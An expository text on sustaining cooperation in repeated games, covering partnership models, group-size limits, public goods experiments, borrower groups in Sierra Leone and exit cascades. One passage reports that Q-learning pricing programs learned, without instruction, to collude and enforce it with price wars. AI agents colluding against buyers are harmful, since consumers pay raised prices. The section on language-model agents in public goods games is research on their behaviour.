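Aiming for the efficient effort of 0.4 would leave the partners worse off than no arrangement at all, so going back to efforts of 0.2 would raise their payoffs rather than punish them. Their best option is to work harder than is efficient. At 0.5 each, success is certain, so a failure can't be bad luck and proves that somebody held back. In the strategy Radner and colleagues give for this case, both partners put in 0.5 until the first failure and then return to the one-shot effort for good. If both follow it, no failure ever occurs and they never carry out the threat.

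With $q$ = 2.5, this strategy requires each partner to discount a payoff by at most about 5% for each period of delay. Patience beyond that adds nothing. Radner and colleagues proved that, for any discount rate above zero, no equilibrium gives the partners an average of more than 0.375 each. When the work is more unpleasant, with $q$ between about 2.79 and 3, they proved the stronger result that every equilibrium falls short of every efficient outcome, including those that favour one partner. Both proofs allow for unequal efforts but not for strategies that involve chance. Radner and colleagues state that the argument extends to such strategies, but they omit the proof because it is lengthy.

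Yet Radner found that partners who see only the results can sustain efficient efforts if they do not discount the future at all and care only about their average payoff over an endless game. Over a long enough record, they can tell whether someone has slacked. Over 1,000 periods, two partners who each put in 0.4 would have about 800 successes, and chance would rarely move the number by more than 40. If one of them had slipped to 0.2 throughout, they would have about 600. The partners can wait for this evidence because no limited stretch of periods affects an endless average. Such a stretch does matter to partners who discount the future even slightly, so Radner's result is a poor guide to very patient partners who still discount, and who still face the limit of 0.375.

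Radner and colleagues also explain why a firm and a single employee can avoid this waste. If only the employee's effort is hidden, the firm can pay the employee more after a good result and less after a bad one. This gives the employee a reason to work, and whatever one side loses, the other gains. Two partners cannot do this when both their efforts are hidden and each result is only a success or a failure. Since either partner may have caused a failure, it must hurt them both, and nobody receives what they lose.

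### Telling who held back

A more detailed result can solve this problem. Suppose a cook and a waiter run a café and see each other's work only through customers' reactions. In a typical week, the chance of complaints about the food is 10%, as is the chance of complaints about the service. If the cook slackens, the chance of food complaints rises to 40% and the chance of service complaints stays at 10%. If the waiter slackens, the chance of service complaints rises to 40% and the chance of food complaints stays at 10%. Whoever slackens gains 1.

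After food complaints, the cook can do the waiter a favour worth 3.33, for example by working some Sundays alone, and the waiter can do the same for the cook after service complaints. Whoever slackens now loses 0.3 × 3.33 = 1 on average, which is enough to deter slackening. When both work, each still does a favour because of bad luck in one week out of ten, but receives one just as often, so the favours cancel out on average. The chance of each kind of complaint when both work is unchanged, and so is $L$, but the loss of 0.33 per week is gone.

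Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin proved a general version of this result. Patient players can get as close as they like to an efficient outcome if one player's shirking changes the pattern of results in a different way from another's. *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players* (Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin, 1990) summarises this condition as the "statistical identification" of a deviator. The public record does not need to prove who shirked in any given period. In equilibrium the cook does not slacken, so food complaints are always bad luck, but they would become more likely only if the cook did slacken.

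The partnership with $q$ = 2.5 fails this condition because it has many possible efforts and only two possible results. A failure is equally likely to follow a small cut in effort by either partner, so nobody can tell who cut back. Two partners who can only work or shirk have the same problem if the result can only be good or bad, which is why Kobayashi and colleagues still find a loss however patient the partners are.

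Green and Porter's cartel fails this condition for a different reason. The market price can take many values, but an extra ton of output lowers it equally whichever firm sells the ton, and Green and Porter consider only strategies that treat all firms alike. Fudenberg and colleagues note that very patient firms can avoid the inefficiency if they can use strategies that treat firms differently. But the firms would have to settle who plays which part without talking, as in the earlier games with many unequal equilibria.

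Identification also deters only those members who expect to be there when the consequences arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a lasting player who meets a series of opponents who each play once. If both sides choose at the same time, the opponents always cheat because nothing that happens later affects them, so the lasting player cheats too. If each opponent moves first and the lasting player can respond at once, they can cooperate. A group with high turnover may therefore need consequences that arrive before members leave.

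### Why size makes it harder

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow, because each would see that the project would fail if he did not do his part. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the burden to the others. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) quote this passage and ask how patience, information and group size trade off.

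When chance doesn't affect the result, a group's size need not affect whether its members keep contributing. Suppose everyone sees only whether all members contributed. A single missing contribution changes what everyone sees, so the same threat to stop contributing can keep members contributing in a group of two or a group of a thousand.

Now suppose that a member who means to contribute fails to do so 1% of the time, a member who means to shirk contributes by accident 1% of the time, and mistakes are independent. If everyone tries to contribute, a pair will see a bad signal about 2% of the time, and a group of a hundred will see one 63% of the time. With a gain from shirking of 1, the formula $g/(L-1)$ gives each member's loss from punishing every bad signal as 0.02 per period in a pair, 0.11 in a group of ten, 1.75 in a group of a hundred, and more than 23,000 in a group of a thousand.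 In the largest group somebody almost always makes a mistake, so one member's shirking barely changes the chance of a bad signal.

Better signals would help. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure signal quality by channel capacity, which is the most that the public signal can reveal in one period about what every member actually did, measured as a reduction in uncertainty. A signal that can only be good or bad carries at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Dividing the capacity by the number of members gives the per-capita channel capacity. For a thousand members sharing a yes-or-no signal, this is at most a thousandth of a bit.

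Their first theorem puts a limit on cooperation. Let $N$ be the number of members, $C$ the channel capacity, and $\delta$ the present value of a payoff of 1 in the next period, so that the discount rate is $1-\delta$. Contributing means forgoing some short-run gain from shirking. In any Nash equilibrium, the average gain that members forgo is at most

$$K\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}$$

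where $K$ depends on how often mistakes happen and how widely payoffs can vary. If the group becomes four times as large and the signal stays the same, the limit falls by half. If the discount rate is much larger than the per-capita capacity, the limit is close to zero and members behave almost as if they would meet only once.

Group size is a serious obstacle when members see only the shared result. Sugaya and Wolitzky name the market price, the level of exploitation of a common resource and a team's output as signals whose information capacity may stay the same as the group grows. Members must then become more patient in proportion to the group's size. Even an exact count of contributions provides little information per member. In a group of a thousand, the count can take 1,001 values, which is at most about ten bits, or a hundredth of a bit per member. When each member has a separate public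 rating, as sellers on eBay do, capacity grows with the group and size need not be an obstacle.

The limit applies to the average member, so a large group can still depend on a few members with strong incentives. For example, if one seller is tempted to provide poor quality but the thousand buyers are not tempted to do anything wrong, a signal about the seller alone is enough. The theorem still holds if only a mediator sees the signal and privately advises each member what to do, so sharing the same information differently cannot overcome the limit.

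The second theorem shows that the amount of information the first theorem requires is almost enough, provided that it arrives in a useful form. The theorem concerns random audits, which publicly reveal each member's action with a fixed probability. Under these audits, patient groups can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes if the discount rate times the logarithm of $N$ is small compared with the per-capita capacity. The logarithm grows slowly, only doubling when a group goes from a hundred members to ten thousand. The proof relies on separate signals about each member, and Sugaya and Wolitzky do not know whether the same conditions are enough when one signal combines everyone's contributions, as a shared result usually does.

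### Punishing everyone

The third theorem concerns groups that can only punish or reward everyone together, as in a price war. More precisely, members' future payoffs always move in fixed proportion to each other. The patience needed for cooperation then grows roughly exponentially with the size of the group. Even perfect information about every member would not help, because the group could use it only to decide whether to punish everyone.

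The group with 1% mistakes shows how quickly this becomes impractical. Members lost far too much when everyone was punished after a single missing contribution, so suppose the group waits until twice the usual number are missing. Members in all three groups in the table then lose an average of about 1 or less per period to punishments. But one shirker is also much less likely to determine whether the group is punished, so the punishment has to be larger.

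| Members | Usual number missing | Number that triggers punishment | What each member must stand to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 285 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | more than a billion billion |

When only the result is seen, a group of a thousand could keep its members contributing if they cared about payoffs hundreds of periods away, but no realistic degree of patience would be enough for a group of ten thousand.

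By contrast, a group could check ten members at random each period and punish only those who failed to contribute. In a group of a thousand, each member has a 1% chance of being checked, so a shirker must stand to lose about 102 if caught. In a group of ten thousand, the chance is 0.1% and the loss must be about 1,020. The punishment grows in proportion to the group's size, and members who were not checked lose nothing. Sugaya and Wolitzky conclude that large groups should target their punishments even when they have too little information to watch everyone.

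The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is a cartel of more than 7,000 members, who make over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. It monitors each member's sales, and can impound a rule-breaker's syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. Fear of a price war does not seem to be why its members obey.

The example fits the theory, but the federation has government backing and its members communicate. Sugaya and Wolitzky call for more systematic evidence, including experiments that compare targeted and collective punishments when information is scarce. They assume that members' mistakes are independent, which would be false if one storm could ruin everyone's work at once. They leave open how much of the theory would still hold in that case.

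### Programs that learn to punish

Green and Porter acknowledged that their strategy could arise without any agreement, but they thought it complicated enough that firms would probably have to discuss it first. In an experiment published in 2021, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let computer programs set the firms' outputs in a market adapted from Green and Porter's, where a low price could result from either a rival's overproduction or weak demand.

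The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program estimates the reward from each action in each situation and gradually comes to favour the best one. Nobody instructed them to collude, and they could not exchange messages. Given enough time to learn, they colluded and enforced it with price wars that began after low prices. Unlike the fixed price wars in Green and Porter's model, these were harshest at first and then faded. They followed drops in demand as well as overproduction, so the programs had also learned to punish each other when none had overproduced.

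Agents can therefore form a trigger strategy without talking. But the programs needed time to finish learning, and a simulated market can give them far more of it than a real one might. They were also much simpler than language models, which start with extensive knowledge of prices and cartels and may reach such a strategy in another way, or not at all. Because a price war punishes every seller, Sugaya and Wolitzky's third theorem gives a reason to expect this kind of collusion among a few sellers rather than thousands.

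## Why contributions decline over repeated rounds

A trigger strategy keeps contributions up only if members expect each other to follow it. But in many laboratory groups, members give a little less in almost every round, even though nobody leaves and the task stays the same.

Researchers usually study this decline with the repeated public goods game. In a common version, each of four players receives 20 units at the start of every round and decides how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, whatever each of them gave. If player i gives $g_i$, that player earns

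$$20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1+g_2+g_3+g_4)$$

Each unit in the pot is worth 1.6 to the group, but only 0.4 of that returns to the player who gave it. Giving a unit therefore costs the giver 0.6 and earns each of the other three 0.4.

| Contributions | A player who gives 20 earns | A player who gives nothing earns |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 20 | 32 | – |
| Three give 20, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 |
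| One gives 20, three give nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

As with the gravel on the shared lane, the only Nash equilibrium of a single round is for nobody to give.

### From half the endowment to a fifth

People start by giving well above that. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used these payoffs with 616 people, mostly students, in Lausanne, Switzerland, in groups that stayed together for nine rounds. In 40 of the groups, players learned only their own earnings after each round. This is result-only feedback, because a player who gave 10 and earned 22 can work out that the pot held 30, so the other three gave 20 between them. These groups gave 49% of their units in the first round and 18% in the ninth.

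Burton-Chellew and West (2021) compared 237 games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and found that contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round. Giving rarely stops altogether, as Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) note in *The stability of conditional cooperation*.

A decline can also reverse in a single round. In 1988, the economist James Andreoni reported that players' contributions jumped back up when they finished a game and learned that they would play again. Later researchers call this the restart effect. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* reports the same pattern under three conditions. Players began by giving just under half of what they had, gave less as the first ten rounds went on, and gave more in round 11, after a break, than in round 10. Under a fourth condition, groups faced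 "extinction", which would exclude their members from the second half. Players in these groups gave more than 80% in each of the first ten rounds and showed no rebound.

A full explanation has to cover why people contribute at the start, why they gradually stop, and why contributions partly recover after a restart.

### Giving a little less than the others

One explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when they expect or see others contributing more. In 2001, the economists Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr looked for them using the strategy method. As *Measuring the Relative Utility Loss of Legitimacy Deviation* describes it, they asked participants how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Researchers using this method typically class a little over half of participants as conditional cooperators and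 between a fifth and a third as free riders.

If conditional cooperators fully match each other's contributions, giving stays at its starting level. But if all four players start by giving 10, and each then gives 80% of the previous round's average, contributions fall to 8 in the second round and 6.4 in the third.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player gives | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
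| Each player earns | 26 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 22.5 |

Nobody in this group wants to free ride on generous partners, yet their contributions fall by nearly 60% in five rounds. The actual decline is slower. Contributions would fall from 49% to 18% over nine rounds if each player gave about 88% of the previous round's average, a shortfall small enough that players might not think of it as holding back.

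Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, concluded that contributions fall mainly because many people want to give somewhat less than others do. They attributed less of the decline to changing beliefs about others and to differences between generous and selfish people. Almost everyone may end up free riding even though most people are not selfish.

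Contributions can also decline when most players match the previous average in full. If three players do so and the fourth never gives anything, the three give 10, 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2 in successive rounds, an even steeper fall than when everyone undermatches. Experimenters therefore can't tell the two cases apart from the decline alone and have to ask players what they expect of each other.

*The Role of the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain-stimulation study, asked participants over ten rounds what they expected others to give. In the first round, the comparison group, which received only sham stimulation, expected the others to give 6.18 units and gave 4.93, about 80% of that. By the tenth round their expectations had roughly halved to 3.11, and they matched them in full, giving 3.14. A fixed wish to give less than others would have kept the gap open, so falling expectations probably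 explain more of the decline here than Fischbacher and Gächter's account allows. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, however, argue that beliefs alone cannot explain the decline. According to Burton-Chellew and Guérin's summary, their study found that people's apparent preference for conditional cooperation itself weakens with experience.

The restart effect, in which contributions jump after an announced fresh start, shows that players' expectations depend on more than the last result. If players always gave 80% of the previous average, contributions would fall from 4.1 to 3.3 in round six with or without a restart. For contributions to rise instead, players have to expect more of each other than they have just seen. The announcement may serve as a focal point for these higher expectations, since everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it too.

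### Learning that giving costs

A rival explanation is that people misjudge the game at first and slowly find out that giving loses them money. Economists call this payoff-based learning.

The best evidence for payoff-based learning comes from games in which nobody could be reacting to other people's generosity. In a "black box" experiment, players choose how much to put in and see what they get back, without knowing that they are in a public goods game with others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite several such experiments in which contributions fell much as they do in the ordinary game. Burton-Chellew, Nax and West (2015), in *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games*, gave players different amounts of information and compared how well several rules of behaviour fitted their choices. The rule that fitted best was one in which players try to raise their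 own income, and conditional cooperation disappeared when the consequences of giving were clearer.

Learning from earnings is hard because they also depend on what other players contribute. A player who cuts a contribution from 10 to 5 keeps 5 more units and loses 2 from the pot, a gain of 3. But if the other three cut their contributions by a total of 10 in the same round, the player loses another 4 and ends up 1 worse off, so a sensible change looks like a mistake. We would therefore expect people to learn slowly, but faster in games where the effect of their own choice stands out. The comparison of 237 games found this, according to *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned to give less even in groups of twelve, and even when each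 unit returned 0.8 to the giver, so that contributing it reduced their earnings by only 0.2. They also learned to give less when the other players were computers that chose at random.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin's own experiment tested the two explanations directly by varying what players saw after each round.

| Players saw | Groups | Change per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
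|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | −1.0 | 24% |
| The others' contributions | 53 | −1.9 | 36% |
| Their own earnings | 40 | −3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | −3.4 | 65% |

Showing players their own earnings made contributions fall nearly twice as fast. Someone who understands the game and sees what the others gave can already calculate those earnings, so the faster decline is hard to explain if players understood the payoffs and were only reacting to each other.

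Other parts of the experiment also suggest confusion. Before the main game, each person played one round with computers that chose at random. They knew that nobody else could benefit from their contributions, but 82% still gave something, and the average contribution was 41%, not far below the 47% that people gave to each other in the first round of the real game. Only 25% correctly answered no when asked whether someone who wants to earn the most in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. When asked about their motives, 54% said they had wanted to make as much money as possible, while 28% said they had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes.

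The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker than the evidence for learning. Burton-Chellew and Guérin describe the effect of seeing others' contributions as negligible, because contributions did not decline significantly faster than in groups that saw nothing. But only 21 groups saw nothing, and the estimate is imprecise enough to allow an effect of up to 2.2 points per round, more than the 1.5 that displaying earnings added. These data are consistent with either a small or a large effect of conditional cooperation.

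Learning also fails to explain why giving rose when players met the computers again for one last round. Players who had seen their earnings gave at least 27%, up from 18% or 19% with people just before. The payoffs were the same, so players who had learned that giving costs them had no reason to give more. The rise looks like another restart effect, or perhaps players still believed that they should match the others and expected a random computer to give more than the people they had just played with.

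Researchers still dispute whether people misunderstand the game. In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), players had to answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could begin, and by the paper's measure at most 4% then misunderstood the game. One reply, *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024), points out that in one of the two studies 74% of the players who had passed the quiz still got the earlier researchers' comprehension question wrong. Another, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024), objects that no comparison group took an ordinary quiz, so nobody can tell whether the stricter one made a difference.

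*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* agrees with Wang and colleagues, because its participants' choices were clearly not random and only 2.8% said they had not fully understood the task. Neither observation is strong evidence that they understood it, because a person who wrongly thinks that matching others earns the most will not choose at random or report being confused.

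### Knowing which round is the last

Most laboratory games have a known end, which gives players a third reason to stop contributing. A selfish player may contribute for a while to keep conditional cooperators contributing, but has no reason to do so in the last round because there are no later rounds to influence.

If the other three players match the previous round's average in full, a selfish player in a ten-round game should give everything up to round 7 and nothing from round 8 on. Giving one unit costs the player 0.6 and raises the average by a quarter of a unit, so the other three together give 0.75 more in the next round, which returns 0.30 to the selfish player. The extra giving then shrinks by a quarter each round, returning another 0.23 and 0.17 in the two rounds after that. The player therefore recovers 0.69 if three rounds remain, which is more than the unit cost, but only 0.53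 if two remain.

If the other three match only 80% of the average, the returns start at 0.24 and shrink by 40% each round. Their total never reaches 0.6, however long the game lasts, so the selfish player should give nothing from the start. Undermatching therefore wears contributions down and also removes the incentive for selfish players to pretend to be cooperative.

The calculation predicts steady contributions followed by a late drop. People do show this drop, and *Reverberation effect of communication in a public goods game* lists a strong fall in the last periods, which economists call the end-game effect, among the standard findings. But contributions have usually been falling for many rounds by then, and a known end does not explain that earlier decline or most of the early giving. In the groups where nobody saw anything, players could not influence what the others did later, yet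 they still gave about a third of their units in the ninth round.

This explanation does, however, predict the restart effect, because additional rounds give selfish players a reason to contribute again. Simple learning explains the effect less well, since a player who has learned that giving loses money should still know it in round 11.

### Borrowers in Sierra Leone

Laboratory games last an hour or two and mostly involve strangers. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. The borrowers took loans in groups, typically of five, and if a group did not repay its loan in full, none of its members could borrow again. The lender recorded only what the group paid each month, not who paid it. This is a threshold game, in which a member can pay less than a fair share as long as the others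 make up the difference.

Groups that went on to another loan still paid less promptly as each loan went on. The share of the monthly amount that they paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points per month during a loan, then rose by 4.2 points at the start of the next, although the members were largely the same. The decline was faster with each new loan. Sabin and colleagues also found this pattern among the 197 groups that received five loans, so changes in which groups remained in the data don't fully explain it.

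Sabin and colleagues conclude that people's motivation wears off. Learning does not explain the decline well, because borrowers on their fourth loan already knew how the scheme worked. Nor does a known end, because the lender set no limit on the number of loans, and payments often rose in the last months of a loan instead of collapsing. In interviews, borrowers described fellow members as "lethargic" or "tired of paying". At least one person had sometimes paid less than a full share in 91% of the groups whose members the researchers interviewed, but everybody had eventually stopped paying in only 3%.

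The cause of the rebounds is less clear, because at each restart the lender's staff both reminded borrowers of their responsibilities and handed over new money. Sabin and colleagues tried to exclude the effect of the money with a second measure, how soon a group paid anything at all, which rose by 2.9 points at restarts. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a borrower with money in hand is still more likely to pay something on time. The borrowers could also talk to each other, put pressure on people who fell behind, and often tell whether a member was unable or unwilling to pay. If contributions decline even then, lack of communication is not the cause, though groups that can't communicate have fewer ways to respond.

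A restart is one of the few remedies that need no messages between group members. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, suggest that ordinary landmarks such as a new week or a new season may also work as restarts. In the Sierra Leone results, each restart delayed the decline for less time than the one before, which is a reason not to rely on restarts too often.

### Groups of language models

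Language models do not reliably follow the human pattern. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. In every round, each agent first chose between a pot without sanctions and one whose members could afterwards spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on punishment took three tokens from its target. The design comes from a 2006 experiment in which people gave an average of 18.3 tokens and nearly all ended up choosing the pot with sanctions.

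The agents could not send messages, but each saw its own record and reasoning from the past five rounds, along with every other agent's choice of pot, contribution, sanctions and payoff. New labels each round hid only the agents' identities. The first four models in the table are ordinary ones, and the rest are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

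| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or less | Chose the pot with sanctions | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
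| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models gave less, but only o1-mini declined steadily to nothing. The low and medium versions of o3-mini gave roughly fixed amounts, while contributions from o1-preview and the high version of o3-mini fluctuated. The ordinary models mostly gave more over time, which is the opposite of what people do in the basic game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retested Llama 3.3 and o1-mini with other payoffs and a reworded prompt, and the contrast between them remained.

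It is doubtful that reasoning is the cause. All the reasoning models came from one company, so something else in their training could be responsible. Within o3-mini, where only the amount of reasoning changed, contributions rose with more reasoning, but payoffs fell. Without sanctions, agents that contributed an average of 12.6 tokens would have earned about 47.5 each. The high-reasoning version earned 37.0, less than the 40 it would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the missing tokens.

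When o1-mini explained its choices, it wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff where there were no sanctions. An agent can work that out from the formula in its prompt without playing the game, so this is not payoff-based learning as Burton-Chellew and his co-authors use the term. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) raise the related concern that a model facing a familiar game with stated payoffs may retrieve a strategy from its training data. They built a game about harvesting a shared resource in which agents had to infer the payoffs from what happened. Their agents also voted on rules and could punish each other, so they were not coordinating through the result alone.

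LLM agents do show the human pattern of declining contributions in a simpler game. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, agents either gave 10 units or kept them, without sanctions. They saw everyone's past choices and payoffs and knew which round would be the last. About 40% to 60% gave at first, and contributions then fell until most agents kept their units.

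Huynh and colleagues multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so giving 10 units left an agent 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 units worse off after its share came back. Agents gave more often when they lost less by giving. They all knew when the game would end and could see each other's choices, so contributions may have fallen because the end was approaching or because others had stopped giving.

The wording of the prompts also affected contributions. Agents given a selfish personality contributed at most about 2% of the time, while those given a cooperative one were still split late in the game, with some contributing and others not. Contributions also fell faster when the prompts were in Vietnamese than when they were in English, although the payoffs were identical. The averages come from only six to ten runs per model, and all the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the specific rates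 may be a poor guide to current systems.

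## What happens when one contributor stops

When one of ten equal contributors stops, the direct loss depends on how contributions combine. If ten people are bailing out a boat and one stops, they remove a tenth less water. If ten villagers each maintain a stretch of flood bank and one neglects his, the village loses all its protection. The loss is also total in a threshold game that needs all ten contributors. If the group has an eleventh contributor, it loses nothing when the first one stops.

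The others may change what they do in response, which can matter more than the direct loss. In the earlier example where ten agents split their total output equally, each puts in an effort of 0.1. If one leaves and gives up its share, each of the other nine now receives a ninth of what it adds, so each raises its effort to about 0.11 and total output stays at 1. If the agent stops working but still collects its tenth, the others have no reason to change, and output falls to 0.9. Neither kind of exit gives the others a reason to stop, but an exit on the flood bank does, because maintaining one stretch is useless when another is down.

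### How exits spread

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of people who act only if enough others do. In his best-known example, one person in a crowd of 100 will riot alone, another will riot if at least one other person does, a third needs two others, and so on up to 99. The first rioter draws in the second, those two draw in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one other had needed two, the riot would have ended with one rioter. The two crowds are almost identical but behave very differently, so what a group does can be a poor guide to what its members want.

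The same process can run in reverse. Suppose ten households share a pump that costs \$100 a year to run, and those still using it split the bill equally. Each household stays as long as its share is no more than the pump is worth to it. One household values the pump at \$100 and would pay for it alone. Another values it at \$50 and needs one other household to share the bill. The rest need two others, three others and so on, up to the last household, which values the pump at \$10 and needs all nine others. With ten households, each pays \$10 and they all stay.

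Then the household that values the pump at \$100 moves away.

| Households left | Bill for each | Lowest value among them |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | \$11.11 | \$10.00 |
| 8 | \$12.50 | \$11.11 |
| 7 | \$14.29 | \$12.50 |
| … | … | … |
| 2 | \$50.00 | \$33.33 |
| 1 | \$100.00 | \$50.00 |

Each time a household leaves, the bill for those remaining rises just above what the pump is worth to one of them, so that household leaves too, until none are left. The nine households that stayed after the move lost the pump even though it was worth about \$193 a year to them in total, nearly twice its running cost.

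The outcome depends heavily on who leaves first. If the \$10 household had moved away instead, the bill would have risen to \$11.11, which all the others were willing to pay. In this chain, when a household that needs k others leaves, exactly k households remain at the end. The group is therefore damaged most when the member who depends least on the others leaves. The others' actions would not be the reason for that member's exit, so the group can't prevent it by behaving well.

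Now suppose the \$10 household values the pump at \$12, so that it needs eight others instead of nine. When the \$100 household moves away, the bill rises to \$11.11 and everybody else stays. The group seems healthy, but if any other household then leaves, the bill rises to \$12.50, at least one more drops out, and the rest follow.

The households need to see only their own bill, a shared result that involves no luck. Luck would make an exit harder to notice. Suppose ten agents together produce an average of 10 units per round, with a standard deviation of 2, and one exit lowers the average to 9. The agents need about 16 rounds before a drop of 1 is twice the standard error of their average. In a group of a hundred with the same relative noise, one exit lowers output by only 1%, and they would need about 1,600 rounds. This delay gives a group time to replace whoever left. But a member can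 also mistake a run of bad luck for an exit and start a cascade when nobody has stopped.

Members often depend on particular people rather than on the total. Suppose ten farms stand in a ring around a lake, and each maintains its stretch of road only if both neighbours maintain theirs. If one farm stops, its two neighbours stop, then their neighbours, and after five steps nobody is maintaining the road. Network researchers call the part of a group that survives this process its k-core, which is the largest set of members who each have at least k links to others in the set. You find it by removing everyone with fewer than k remaining links and repeating until everyone left has at least k.

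More links make the ring sturdier. If each farm is linked to the two nearest farms on either side and needs three of the four to continue, any one farm can stop without causing others to stop. Two farms on opposite sides of the lake can also stop without affecting the rest, but if two adjacent farms stop, the other eight eventually stop too. The computer scientists Kshipra Bhawalkar, Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors used the k-core to ask which members an organiser should pay to stay. In the original ring, paying the two neighbours of the farm that stopped would keep the other seven going.

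### Members who never contribute

In a large group, at least one member probably won't contribute, whatever the others do. The economist Glenn Ellison studied strangers who meet in random pairs and cooperate because anyone who sees a defection will start defecting against everybody. He noted in 1994 that a single "crazy" player who always defected would ruin this arrangement.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that, under certain conditions, no other strategy would work either. Their theorem assumes that a member's payoff depends only on that member's own action and on how many others take each action, and that not contributing always leaves a member better off by at least some fixed amount. It also assumes that each member may be a "bad apple" who never contributes, and that nobody knows exactly how many there are. In every Nash equilibrium, the members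 who are not bad apples contribute a share of the time that falls towards zero as the group grows.

In the proof, an ordinary member imitates a bad apple. If there are n bad apples, the group then behaves as if there were n + 1. When n and n + 1 are almost equally likely, the group can't treat the two cases very differently on average, so the imitator does nearly as well as a real bad apple. Since bad apples do better than contributors, ordinary members would rather imitate them unless ordinary members hardly ever contribute.

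Let $c$ be the advantage of not contributing, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible payoffs. Let $\Delta$ measure how much one extra bad apple changes the odds of seeing each possible number of them. Ordinary members can then contribute at most this share of the time:

$$\frac{1+c}{c}\,\Delta$$

Suppose members meet in random pairs, and each time a member contributes, the contributor loses 1 and the partner gains 2. Then $c$ is about one third. If each member independently has a 1% chance of being a bad apple, the limits are as follows.

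| Members | Expected number of bad apples | Most that others can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | no limit |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50% of the time |
| 10,000 | 100 | 16% of the time |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% of the time |

The limit is the same however patient the members are. It holds even if everyone can see every action, because the group can't punish one member without hurting everyone, as in a price war.

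The problem is that members don't know how many bad apples there are. If everyone knew that exactly three members never contributed, a fourth would be noticed, and the rest could threaten to stop contributing. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the artificial example of a group that knows the number is even, so a single member imitating a bad apple would make it odd. The theorem also has less force when the expected number of bad apples stays small as the group grows, because one more is still noticeable.

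A contributor can fail to cooperate without being selfish. In a cartel, for example, a firm might not realise the others are colluding and so produce what it would in an ordinary market. If an unpredictable number of firms do this, the industry's total profits fall towards zero as the number of firms in it grows.

### Which punishments help

*Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) finds that treating members differently helps a group only if the group can keep a non-contributor's payoff below the average. If every available punishment hurts the others at least as much as the non-contributor, cooperation still fails in large groups.

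Rewards from other members are not enough to remove the advantage of not contributing. Suppose members can pay each other for contributing, and a bad apple neither contributes nor pays. The payments only move money among the others without raising their average, so the bad apple still does better than average by avoiding the cost of contributing. Compulsory fines can work because they take money from members who do not contribute.

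Refusing to help can also work if members know whom they are dealing with. Ordinary members can help each other and refuse to help bad apples, who then fall below the average. But this fails if bad apples benefit too much from the help that others give each other. Say an act of help costs the helper $C$, gives the partner $B$ and gives everybody else $X$. In a group of $N$, each act then raises a bystander's payoff by $X$ and the average payoff by

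$$\frac{B-C+(N-2)X}{N}$$

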